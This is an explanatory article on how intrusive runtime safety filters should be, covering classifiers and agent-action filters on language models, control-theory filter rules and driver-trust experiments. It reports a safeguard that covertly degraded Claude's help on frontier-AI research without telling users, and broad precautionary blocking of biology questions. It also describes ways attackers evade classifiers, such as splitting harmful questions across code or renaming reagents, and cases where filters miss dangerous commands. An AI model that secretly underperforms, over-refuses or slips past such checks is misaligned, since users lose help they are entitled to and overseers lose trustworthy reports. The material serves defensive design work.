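# How intrusive runtime safety filters on AI systems should be

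## What a runtime safety filter does and what makes it intrusive

A runtime safety filter checks each action or output a system proposes while the system is in use, and can change or stop it before it takes effect. Engineers built such filters for machines that move, such as cars, aircraft and walking robots. Companies now also put them around large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and around agents, which are language models that use software tools to run commands, edit files or buy things for a user. People mostly notice a filter when it interferes with what they are doing, as when a steering wheel pulls against the driver's hands or a chatbot declines a question that the user had an ordinary reason to ask. A filter that never interfered would stop nothing, so designers have to choose how much interference to accept and what form it should take.

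Safety training, unlike a filter, changes the model itself. For example, a developer may train a model on human ratings until it declines to give bomb-making instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" during development from external ones that monitor and control a system in use. An operator can add, adjust or remove a filter without retraining the model. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool use, gives a reason for having both: the external check catches mistakes that the trained model still makes. Users often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter.

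### The parts of a filter and where it sits

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define a filter by three parts: a monitor, a rule for intervening and a fallback. The monitor takes the current situation and the proposed action and returns a number, Δ. In their design, Δ estimates the closest the system would come to failure if it took that action and then did everything possible to stay safe. If Δ is above zero, the rule lets the action go ahead. Otherwise the fallback replaces it, for example with braking, a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Control theory describes formally when such a filter can guarantee safety. Pandya and colleagues complain that most filters for language models consist of little more than a monitor, so refusing becomes the fallback by default.

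One monitor can serve quite different rules. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to judge each step an agent proposes and to give probabilities for three verdicts: execute, ask the user, or refuse. If "refuse" is the most probable verdict, the filter refuses. Otherwise it computes

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and runs the action only if q reaches a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing. Then q is about 0.67, so the action runs if the threshold is 0.5, and the user gets a question if it is 0.8. The monitor's judgement is the same in both cases.

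A filter can check what goes into a model, what comes out, or what an agent is about to do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks inputs and outputs at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It uses classifiers, smaller models that sort text into allowed and disallowed. They assess the user's prompt alone, then read the answer in batches alongside the prompt while the main model is still writing. They read the two together because attackers had learned to make each seem harmless on its own. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, and others had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Because the classifiers check the answer as it is written, the filter can stop it partway through.

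A filter on an agent checks proposed actions before they are carried out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a filter for the company's programming agent. File reads and edits inside the user's project go through without a classifier check, while commands that could do real damage go to a classifier first. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive rationalisation cannot affect its decision. A separate probe scans the web pages and files the agent reads, and attaches a warning where the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Some toolkits cover every stage, such as NeMo Guardrails, which *guardscope* (2026) describes as providing checks on input, output and execution.

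### From a warning to a refusal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a certain plant toxin stops the heart and how much of it is dangerous. The same words could come from a nursing student, a novelist, the parent of a child who has just eaten a berry or, very occasionally, someone planning a poisoning.

The mildest response is to answer in full and add a warning. A filter could also steer the answer, changing its content but still serving the user's purpose. Here it might shift the answer towards symptoms and emergency treatment. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot only says to take a bowl, the child could put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter changes the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The child still gets help and probably never learns that the filter changed the answer.

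A partial answer about a toxin would explain how it acts but leave out doses and extraction. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, favour this approach for "dual-use" requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, because a model can often answer them safely at a high level. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates dual use with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. OpenAI trains the model itself to withhold such details, but a filter that cut them from a finished answer would have much the same effect for the user.

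Anthropic has used a different fallback for toxicology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a dual-use question to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, but it would be less useful to someone planning a poisoning, and possibly to a pharmacologist as well.

Holding the request for approval, so that a person decides before anything happens, makes most sense when an agent is involved, such as one about to order the compound from a supplier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the options products give that person. Some only let the user allow or deny the action, many let the user make the choice permanent, and a few let the user edit the action before approving it.

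The last option is refusal, though for an agent even this can work as a kind of steering. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, a blocked action goes back to the agent with a short reason, and the agent proposes another from the same point. The user may notice only that the job takes slightly longer.

When a car drifts out of its lane, a safety filter has a similar range of options. It can sound a warning, nudge the steering, slow the car while leaving the steering to the driver, or take over the wheel and brakes. Asking for approval is hardly practical when there is only a second to act. Refusal has no safe equivalent here because, as Pandya and colleagues point out, an AI system that declines to steer a fast car away from an obstacle can cause the crash by doing nothing.

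### Six measures of intrusiveness

Six separate measures describe intrusiveness better than a single ranking of these responses from gentle to harsh. A request for approval, for example, alters nothing but may still interrupt more than a switch to a weaker model does.

The easiest aspect of a filter's intrusiveness to measure is how often it acts. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

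The size of a filter's change is simple to measure in a car but harder to measure in a conversation. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) computes the distance between the driver's steering and pedal inputs and the inputs the car finally receives. Text has no equally natural measure, though few people would dispute that removing a paragraph is a smaller change than removing the whole answer.

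A filter can be intrusive whether it acts early or late. If it brakes well before a bend, it may be correcting a driver who was about to brake anyway. If it waits until the last possible moment, it leaves the driver alone for longer but then has to act abruptly. Similarly, a chat filter can block an answer before the first word or cut it off in the middle.

The operator decides whether the user can see the intervention. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the user will see a notice whenever a conversation moves to a weaker model, and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it.

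Users may have less power to overrule a filter than its settings suggest. Users of Opus 5 can turn off automatic model switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The user may edit the message or manually send it to the weaker model, but the original request still does not go through to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, which the classifier in Claude Code is designed never to approve. A user who wants such a command run must leave auto mode or run it themselves.

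The sixth measure is whether the effect of the intervention can be undone. A mistaken block in auto mode usually leads to one retry, as the agent looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is available. A driver cannot undo an emergency swerve. Whether the *blocked action* could have been undone is a separate question, which affects how much intrusion is worth having. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies agents' actions by reversibility and by the damage a mistake would do.

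A filter can do well on one measure of intrusiveness and badly on another, so counting interventions alone can identify the wrong filter as the more intrusive one. Oh and colleagues had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator, either without help or with one of two filters that shared the same monitor. One filter waited until the last moment and then took over completely, while the other made small corrections that stayed close to what the driver was doing. The smoother filter acted more often (30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184, against 0.305), and its drivers reported a stronger sense of being in control.

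The other case comes from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Willison's blog post *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes a safeguard that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. Users saw no refusal and no delay, so the safeguard seemed about as unobtrusive as a filter can be. But they also couldn't know they were getting worse help, so they had no reason to object or go elsewhere. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible.

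### False positives and false negatives

All of this would matter less if monitors were always right. A false positive is a harmless request or action that the monitor flags as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. Anthropic tested the auto mode filter on 10,000 commands from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 dangerous actions that its agent had really attempted. The published rates translate into roughly these counts:

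| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 40 (false positives) | 9,960 |
| 52 dangerous actions | 43 | 9 (false negatives) |

The filter works in two stages. The first is a quick check instructed to err towards blocking. On its own, it would have blocked about 850 of the ordinary actions and missed only three or four of the dangerous ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged, and clears about 810 harmless actions but also five or six dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted, for example by treating a request to "clean up" some code as consent to overwrite its history.

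With only 52 cases, a single one moves the miss rate by about two percentage points. The table's two rows also come from separate collections, so they cannot show what share of blocked actions in daily use are harmless. That share depends on how common dangerous actions are (the base rate). A miss rate also does not carry over from one test to another. In a later experiment, Anthropic inserted one plainly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. The filter blocked 937 of those commands, and the testers, who had to approve or reject them by hand, blocked 143. Human approval is evidently a fallback that also misses dangerous commands.

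A monitor that can ask about an action, as a third verdict, can make more kinds of error. Chen and colleagues count how often a monitor asks about an action it should have run, and how often it runs one it should have asked about. The language model DeepSeek-V3, used as a monitor, asked needlessly in only 3.7% of cases, but it ran more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most were innocent. It uses the term "safety margin" for requests that a filter blocks as a precaution even though they are very probably harmless. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin, and the number of biology requests going to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

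### The question in dispute

Researchers still disagree about how far a filter should go when its monitor may be mistaken. One position is that it should change as little as safety requires and leave the user with something usable. Pandya and colleagues argue that blocking is often a poor way to prevent harm, because harm depends on where a sequence of actions leads, and a filter that can correct an action offers a way to avoid harm that a refusal does not. Oh and colleagues add that drivers may lose confidence in a system that takes over abruptly.

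The other position is that some dangers call for a firm and broad block, even if it causes many false positives. Anthropic argues this for biology because vaccine research can require growing the pathogen the vaccine targets, skilled attackers can pose as researchers, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The company adds that blocking broadly let it release the model to everyone else weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a more precise filter.

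The two sides tend to have different users in mind. A racing driver and the filter's designer both want the car to stay on the track, so a small correction serves them both. Someone trying to make a weapon wants exactly what the filter is meant to withhold, and may be able to use whatever a gentler response leaves in. The filter often has to select a response before anyone knows which kind of user it is dealing with.

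## Minimal intervention and last-resort override in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, deals mostly with cooperative users and offers two rules for intervening. The last-resort rule, which engineers call "least restrictive", leaves the user alone until the last moment at which the machine can still avoid a crash, and then takes over completely. The barrier rule, which they call "minimally invasive", starts earlier and changes the user's action only as far as a safety condition requires. Despite the similar terms, the two rules can affect a driver quite differently on the same stretch of road.

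### The safe set and the safety value function

Both rules need a definition of failure. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings many kinds of filter under one theory, begins with a *failure set*, the set of all states the machine must never enter. A state is a list of numbers, such as a car's position and speed, that is enough to predict what the machine can do next. For a car heading towards a wall, the failure set contains every state in which the car has hit the wall.

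A state outside the failure set can still lead inevitably to failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, too fast to stop in time. A *safe set* therefore contains only states from which some course of action avoids failure permanently. The largest such set is the maximal safe set, and failure is unavoidable from any state outside it.

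The *safety value function* gives each state a number, V, which is the closest the machine will come to failure if it does everything possible to stay safe from now on. If V is positive, the machine can avoid failure with some margin. If V is zero, it can avoid failure only by responding perfectly, and if V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

A car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. If it brakes fully from d metres away, the distance left between it and the wall when it stops is V = d − v²/16 metres. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 25 m, so V is 5 when the wall is 30 m away and −5 when it is 20 m away.

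Few machines allow such a neat formula. Engineers usually have to compute V from a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(state) = the smaller of (the margin now) and (the best V reachable in one step)

The margin is the present distance from failure. The equation takes the smaller of the margin and the best reachable value because V is the closest approach to failure, whether that happens now or later. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, the margin is 30. One second of full braking brings it to 14 m and 12 m/s, where V is 14 − 9 = 5. If it held its speed for that second instead, it would be 10 m from the wall, and V would be −15. The best reachable value is therefore 5, which is smaller than 30, so V is 5 now, as the formula also gives.

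A computer can solve the equation by laying a grid over all possible states, setting V to the present margin at every point, and repeating the update until the values stop changing. But the grid grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, solve a five-variable case in which a small vehicle on a race track is described by its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. Their safe set shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as the speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

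For anything larger, engineers usually approximate V, often by training a neural network. Oh and colleagues trained one for the racing simulator. It received 133 numbers about the car and its surroundings, and training took over three weeks.

### The last-resort rule

Once V is available, the last-resort rule takes two lines:

- If V is above zero, apply the user's action unchanged.
- Otherwise, apply the action that leads to the highest V.

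A real controller checks the state only at intervals, so looking one step ahead is safer. A car at 20 m/s covers 2 m in a tenth of a second, so V could drop below zero between checks, before a filter that waits for it to reach zero can act. Hsu and colleagues' version therefore tests the state that the user's action would lead to, and overrides the action if V would be negative there.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a last-resort override saved a pilot. A student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings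 level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It makes sense for this system to wait before intervening, because a fighter pilot can have good reasons to dive towards the ground, and a filter that corrected every dive early would get in the way on most flights.

The rule can work poorly when the user persists with the action it overrides. Suppose the car's brakes are slightly stronger than in the filter's model. Full braking then lifts V a little above zero, the filter returns control to the driver, who is still pressing the accelerator, and V drops to zero again. The car may switch between braking and accelerating many times a second. Hsu and colleagues call this chatter and give it as a reason to design filters with a smoother transition.

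### The barrier rule

A control barrier function, usually written h, is a measure of safety that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the basic mathematics dates to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h is not falling at the edge. His condition applies only at the edge, so a filter based on it alone would not act until the system got there.

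Early control barrier functions went too far the other way. They required h not to fall anywhere in the set, which forbids a machine to use up any of its room even when it has plenty. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the requirement. They let h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. In its simplest form the condition is

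rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designer picks. With α = 1 per second, h may shrink at a rate of up to 100% of its current value per second. If it always shrinks at exactly that rate, about 37% of it is left after one second and 14% after two, and it never reaches zero.

At each moment the filter searches for the action closest to the user's that satisfies this condition. If the user's action already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. For many machines the search is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues mention related controllers that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

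"Closest" depends on how the designer measures distance. Designers usually measure the size of the difference between the two actions at that instant, though Hobbs and colleagues note that a designer could also add up the deviation over time. If the action includes both steering and braking, the designer also has to decide how much steering is equivalent to a given amount of braking.

### A car approaching a wall

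The same car shows how far apart the two rules are. It travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the driver, who has not noticed the wall, holds a steady speed. Both filters can use the same safety measure, because here the value function is itself a barrier function:

h = d − v²/16

Under the last-resort rule, the filter does not intervene until h reaches zero, 25 m from the wall. It then brakes at the full 8 m/s² for two and a half seconds, and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

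The barrier rule needs the rate at which h changes. The distance d shrinks at v metres per second. If the car accelerates at a (negative when it brakes), then v²/16 grows at v × a/8. So h changes at −v − va/8, and the condition with α = 1 becomes

−v − va/8 ≥ −h

Rearranging gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ 8(h/v − 1)

A driver holding a steady speed has a = 0, which the filter allows as long as h is at least v. At 20 m/s, h drops to 20 when d = 45 m, so the filter first acts 20 m earlier than the last-resort filter would. If the car is still doing 20 m/s at 40 m, h is 15 and the limit on a is −2 m/s², which is light braking. At 30 m and the same speed, the limit would be −6 m/s².

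The car slows as the filter works, so by the time it is 30 m from the wall the limit is only about −4 m/s². If the driver never reacts, the braking keeps increasing as the car nears the wall, peaks at about 6.5 m/s² nearly three seconds after the filter first acts, and then eases off. The last-resort car stops 3.5 seconds after passing the 45 m mark. At that moment the barrier car is a little under a metre from the wall, still moving at about 2 m/s, and it continues slowly towards the wall without touching it.

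The barrier filter's effect also depends on what the driver does. If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s² when the wall is 40 m away, the filter doesn't intervene, because it requires only 2 m/s² of braking there. A driver who tries to accelerate at 3 m/s² when the wall is still 50 m away gets only 2 m/s², because the filter restricts hard acceleration before it restricts a steady speed.

### What changing α does

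The designer's choice of α determines how early the filter steps in and how gently it begins. If the driver holds a constant speed v, the filter first acts when h falls to v/α. At 20 m/s, this happens 25 + 20/α metres from the wall. All the figures below are for a car still travelling at 20 m/s, with braking as a negative number.

| α (per second) | Filter first acts | Limit at 40 m (m/s²) | Limit at 30 m (m/s²) |
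|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 m | −5 | −7 |
| 1 | 45 m | −2 | −6 |
| 2 | 35 m | +4 | −4 |
| 4 | 30 m | +16 | 0 |

With α = 4, the limit at 40 m is higher than an ordinary car could reach, so the driver is free to do anything there. At 25 m, every version requires the full 8 m/s² of braking. As α grows, braking builds from none to hard over a shorter distance, and the barrier rule becomes very similar to the last-resort rule.

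If α is zero, the condition becomes the strict one from the early barrier functions, under which h may never decrease. The limit is then −8 m/s² at any distance, so a car moving towards the wall would have to brake as hard as it could even from a kilometre away. This is why engineers wanted a weaker condition.

Oh and colleagues use a setting called γ for the same purpose in a filter that works in discrete steps. The value after each step must be at least γ times the value before it. Their controller ran 30 times a second, and at that rate α = 1 corresponds to a γ of about 0.967, which lets the value fall by at most 3.3% per step.

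### Two different ideals

An ideal "least restrictive" filter forbids as little as possible. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a filter exists in theory. It overrides an action only if the action would take the machine out of the maximal safe set. Their definition does not require the override to resemble the user's action, and the last-resort rule ignores that action completely when it intervenes. If a driver is steering sensibly but braking too late, the fallback takes over the steering as well as the braking.

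Minimal change concerns the size of the correction. The barrier rule finds the smallest correction that meets its condition, but that condition is stricter than safety requires, so the rule also corrects people who were in no danger. A driver who has seen the wall might plan to hold 20 m/s until it is 30 m away and then brake at 7 m/s². This is hard braking, but the car would stop with 1.4 m to spare. A last-resort filter would never interfere, while a barrier filter with α = 1 would begin braking at 45 m, 15 m before the driver intended to.

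The barrier rule also minimises only the change at each moment. If a driver never reacts to the wall, both filters must slow the car by the same 20 m/s. One brakes fully for two and a half seconds, and the other brakes more gently for longer. Which is less intrusive depends partly on how people respond, and Oh and colleagues' racing experiment provides direct evidence on this.

A designer can try to combine the ideals by waiting until an action would leave the safe set and then making the smallest correction that prevents it. Setting γ to zero in Oh and colleagues' rule has roughly this effect. It would hardly help the driver approaching the wall. Because the filter acts so late, at 25 m and 20 m/s, the only safe action is full braking, so the smallest correction is also the largest and the override is abrupt.

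### Smaller safe sets

In the wall example, both rules protected the maximal safe set because h was the true value function. Hsu and colleagues note that a smooth enough value function can always serve as a barrier function, and Oh and colleagues built their filter on this fact. When nobody can compute the value function, engineers look for another h that meets the barrier condition, but Wang and colleagues warn that its safe set is often smaller than the maximal one. There is no general recipe for finding a good h, though building the filter is easy once one has been found.

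A cruise-control example from Ames and colleagues (2016) shows how much extra distance a cautious safety condition can require. A car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, even if that car suddenly brakes, and neither may brake harder than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Ames and colleagues derive two barrier functions for this, one that is exact when air resistance and rolling friction are ignored and a simpler, more cautious one. For a car doing 20 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s, the exact function requires a gap of about 65 m and the simpler one about 97 m. The simpler function requires 32 m more because it bases the 1.8-second gap on the car's original speed even after the car has slowed down. In simulation, both kept the required gap, and the car using the exact function followed more closely.

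Too much caution makes a machine useless, as with a robot that avoids collisions by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the exit ramp because they could not find a provably safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

A smaller safe set can leave room to recover from errors. Ames and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that if noise or a modelling error pushes a machine out of its safe set, the same barrier condition that normally keeps it inside drives it back in. This only works if recovery is physically possible. A car outside the maximal safe set will hit the wall whatever the filter does. But if the designer bases h on gentle braking of 4 m/s², the safe set ends 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and a car that strays over that line can still brake harder than 4 m/s² and get back. In exchange, the driver gives up 25 m that the maximal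 safe set would have allowed.

### What the guarantees assume

Hsu and colleagues show that neither rule needs a perfect value function to be safe. Their central theorem has two conditions. The monitor may approve an action only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards, and the filter must reject every action that fails this check whenever the fallback itself passes it. If the machine starts in a state from which the fallback works, it then stays safe indefinitely, because every approved action leaves the fallback able to keep it safe. The proof assumes nothing about the user, so it holds whether a driver is trying to hit the wall or has not seen it.

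The fallback has to work, however, and a weak one restricts the user more. If the fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², the last-resort rule has to act at 50 m, whereas a fallback that brakes at the full 8 m/s² could wait until 25 m. Improving the emergency manoeuvre therefore also makes the filter less intrusive in normal operation.

The model of the machine also has to be right. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. Suppose rain has cut the car's braking to 5 m/s², but the filter is still set for 8. If the driver holds 20 m/s, the last-resort filter starts braking 25 m from the wall, and the car hits it at about 12 m/s. The barrier filter with α = 1 starts at 45 m but brakes too gently at first, and the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s. With α = 0.5, the car would stop in time. Braking earlier helps here, but the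 proof behind the filter no longer applies, so it is luck that the car stops in time.

Designers can build such uncertainty into the model. The Bellman equation then describes a game in which the controller picks its best action and an imaginary opponent picks the worst weather, brakes or wind within stated limits. If those limits allow braking as weak as 5 m/s², the last-resort filter will act at 40 m, even on dry days. Alternatively, designers can accept a small probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider that reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it for cars, where rare events cause much of the harm.

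Learned value functions weaken the guarantee further. A neural network that approximates V may be wrong in states that were rare in its training, and Hsu and colleagues say that filters relying on such a network alone have no guarantees, though they have been useful in practice. Oh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own filter and rely on its measured safety record. One remedy is to have the network propose a fallback and a separate program simulate it before each action is taken. This restores a guarantee if the simulation covers everything that could happen, but it makes the filter somewhat more cautious.

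All of this also assumes that someone can specify the failure set. Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that safety guarantees promise "absolute safety" by defining a guarantee as ruling out a specified class of failures under specified operating conditions. A filter designed to keep a car from hitting a wall does not guarantee that the car will avoid cyclists. Collisions are fairly easy to define numerically. Pandya and colleagues, who apply the theory to language-model agents, can do the same for a shopping assistant by defining failure as a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living, but many of the harms people fear from a chatbot's answer have no such measure.

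## Trust and the sense of control

A filter can satisfy every condition in the previous section and still work badly if people distrust it or rely on it too much. Control theory determines when a filter has to act, but researchers use experiments and interviews to study how drivers and pilots respond when it does. These studies mostly look at trust, reliance and the sense of agency.

### How researchers measure the three

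Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to something else, such as a machine. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, but the questions do not suit every system. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports that the distrust items on a common questionnaire, Jian's trust scale, fitted poorly when pilots were judging a tool that predicts dangerous weather. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, criticize most research for treating trust as fixed and propose a measure that covers a person's whole experience with a system.

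Reliance is a behavior, such as braking later because the car will brake anyway. Researchers can observe it directly, for example by switching a system off without warning and recording how well the driver copes. Trust and reliance usually go together, but a driver may distrust a lane-keeping system and still leave it on because the off switch is hard to find in the menus.

The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions are producing what happens. Oh and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how closely the action that takes effect matches the one the person intended. They measure it by the size of the filter's corrections to the driver's inputs and by drivers' ratings, from 1 to 5, of two statements, one about feeling in control and one about times when the vehicle "wasn't doing what I wanted". A beginner who skids off the track with no filter could agree with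 the second statement, so the score partly reflects how well the person drives.

### Two filters on a racetrack

Oh and colleagues' racing experiment compares the last-resort filter with a smooth filter, which is a version of the barrier rule. The 83 volunteers drove a powerful car around a simulated Silverstone circuit against a slower opponent. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for a ten-minute test session, then for five more minutes without help. In the test session, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had neither. They knew only that they might receive help from an AI, so the unassisted group also controlled for the placebo effect. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction.

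The two filters shared an emergency manoeuvre as well as a monitor, but they differed in how they combined that manoeuvre with the driver's input. A common formula for such combinations appears in Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*:

applied input = λ × (driver's input) + (1 − λ) × (automatic input)

If λ is 1, the driver has full control, and if it is 0, the machine does. The last-resort filter switches λ straight from 1 to 0. The smooth filter tries 2,000 mixtures of the two inputs at each step and, among those that meet the safety condition, picks the one closest to the driver's input. A search over all possible inputs might have found smaller corrections, but when Oh and colleagues tried this, errors in the monitor's neural network made the filter less safe.

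The smooth filter was not especially cautious. It checked the safety value thirty times a second and let it fall by up to 30% between checks. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, a filter with that setting would first act only about two metres before the last-resort filter. The figure doesn't carry over exactly to a racetrack and a learned network, but it suggests that blending the correction with the driver's input mattered more than acting early. The experiment did not test the two separately.

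Oh and colleagues chose the setting after trying the filter themselves. They then tested ten settings with an automated driver instead of a person. Stricter settings gave a smoother ride but changed the driver's input more, so a designer who uses the barrier rule still has to trade comfort against the driver's control.

With human drivers, the smooth filter acted about 30% of the time and the last-resort filter about 20%. The smooth filter changed the driver's input by 0.184 on average and the last-resort filter by 0.305, but these averages appear to include the moments when the filters did nothing. If so, the average change while a filter was acting was about 0.61 for the smooth filter and 1.55 for the last-resort filter, two and a half times as large.

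### What the drivers reported

The table compares the smooth filter with each alternative in the middle session. "No clear difference" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| | Compared with last-resort filter | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | No clear difference | Less often |
| Collisions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | No clear difference | Higher |
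| Feeling of control | Higher | No clear difference |
| Feeling of smoothness | Higher | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the assistant | No clear difference | Higher |

The two filters were about equally safe, so the case for the smooth filter over the last-resort one rests on how it felt to drive with. Drivers with the last-resort filter reported less control and a jerkier drive than in their own first session, and the car's recorded motion was also jerkier under that filter. Drivers with the smooth filter were more satisfied with their race than those who drove without a filter, which suggests that people will put up with frequent small corrections if these keep them on the track.

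Oh and colleagues go further than their data support when they conclude that the smooth filter "does not compromise human agency" compared with having no filter. The unassisted drivers gave the highest average rating for control, and with fewer than thirty people in each group, a moderate loss of control could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The results on trust are weaker than they look. Drivers trusted the smooth filter more than the unassisted group trusted "the AI Assistant", but this means little because that group's assistant never did anything. The difference in trust between the two working filters, which is the useful comparison, was not significant. Drivers also rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than the unassisted group rated its inactive one, but the two statements about predictability hardly measured the same thing. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure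 of how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

### Driving without the filter afterwards

A filter that prevents mistakes may also prevent people from learning from them. Oh and colleagues looked for this in the third session, when nobody had help. The unassisted group's average lap time improved from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest with the filter on, then slowed down without it and ended slightly behind the unassisted group.

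None of these differences in lap time was significant, and they have other possible explanations. A lap took about three minutes, so a five-minute session had room for little more than one. Drivers had to restart from a standstill after every crash, so lap times partly reflect crashes. People who lose a filter that prevents crashes will also naturally slow down, which does not necessarily mean that they drive worse than if they had never used it. Oh and colleagues call the pattern a tendency, which seems fair.

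Clearer evidence comes from an experiment on steering guidance, in which a motor gently turns the wheel towards the middle of the lane. Thirty-two volunteers each drove a simulator five times at a fixed 100 km/h, on a lane 3.6 m wide. One drive had no guidance, and two had continuous guidance at normal or double strength. In the other two, guidance started only when the car was heading more than half a metre from the centre. The simpler of these two systems stopped as soon as the car was back within half a metre, while the other kept guiding until the car was almost central. Near the end of each drive, the guidance failed without warning just before a curve.

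The errors below are each driver's largest distance from the centre of the lane, averaged over all drivers, in that curve and in an identical earlier one.

| Guidance | Error with guidance on (m) | Error after it failed (m) | Satisfaction (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Beyond half a metre only | 0.42 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Beyond half a metre, then back to centre | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
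| Continuous | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

Drivers with strong continuous guidance steered best while it worked, but after it failed they strayed significantly further than drivers who had used either of the occasional systems or no system. The effect was brief and the drivers stayed in their lane, but it appeared after only about six and a half minutes of driving.

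Relying on the strong guidance was reasonable while it worked, because a driver who let go of the wheel would have stayed 0.16 m from the centre on average, compared with 0.23 m for people steering unaided. Some drivers did almost let go, while others pushed back against the motor. With the simpler of the occasional systems, the car was beyond the half-metre limit only 2.8% of the time, so drivers steered manually almost throughout and had little assistance to come to depend on.

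The experiment supports the smooth filter in one respect. Drivers were more satisfied with normal continuous guidance than with the simpler occasional system, which some called annoying and hard to interpret. This was the only significant difference in satisfaction, and the occasional systems prevented large errors just as well over the whole drive. A designer who cares mostly about comfort would choose continuous guidance, but a designer who expects the system to fail sometimes has a good reason to choose occasional guidance.

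People may also offset the safety a system adds by taking more risk. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), drivers chose their own speed on a narrow, winding lane. They drove about 7 km/h faster on average with continuous steering guidance than without it. Guidance that acted only outside a band around the lane's centre did not have this effect.

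### Robot arms and the wrong guess

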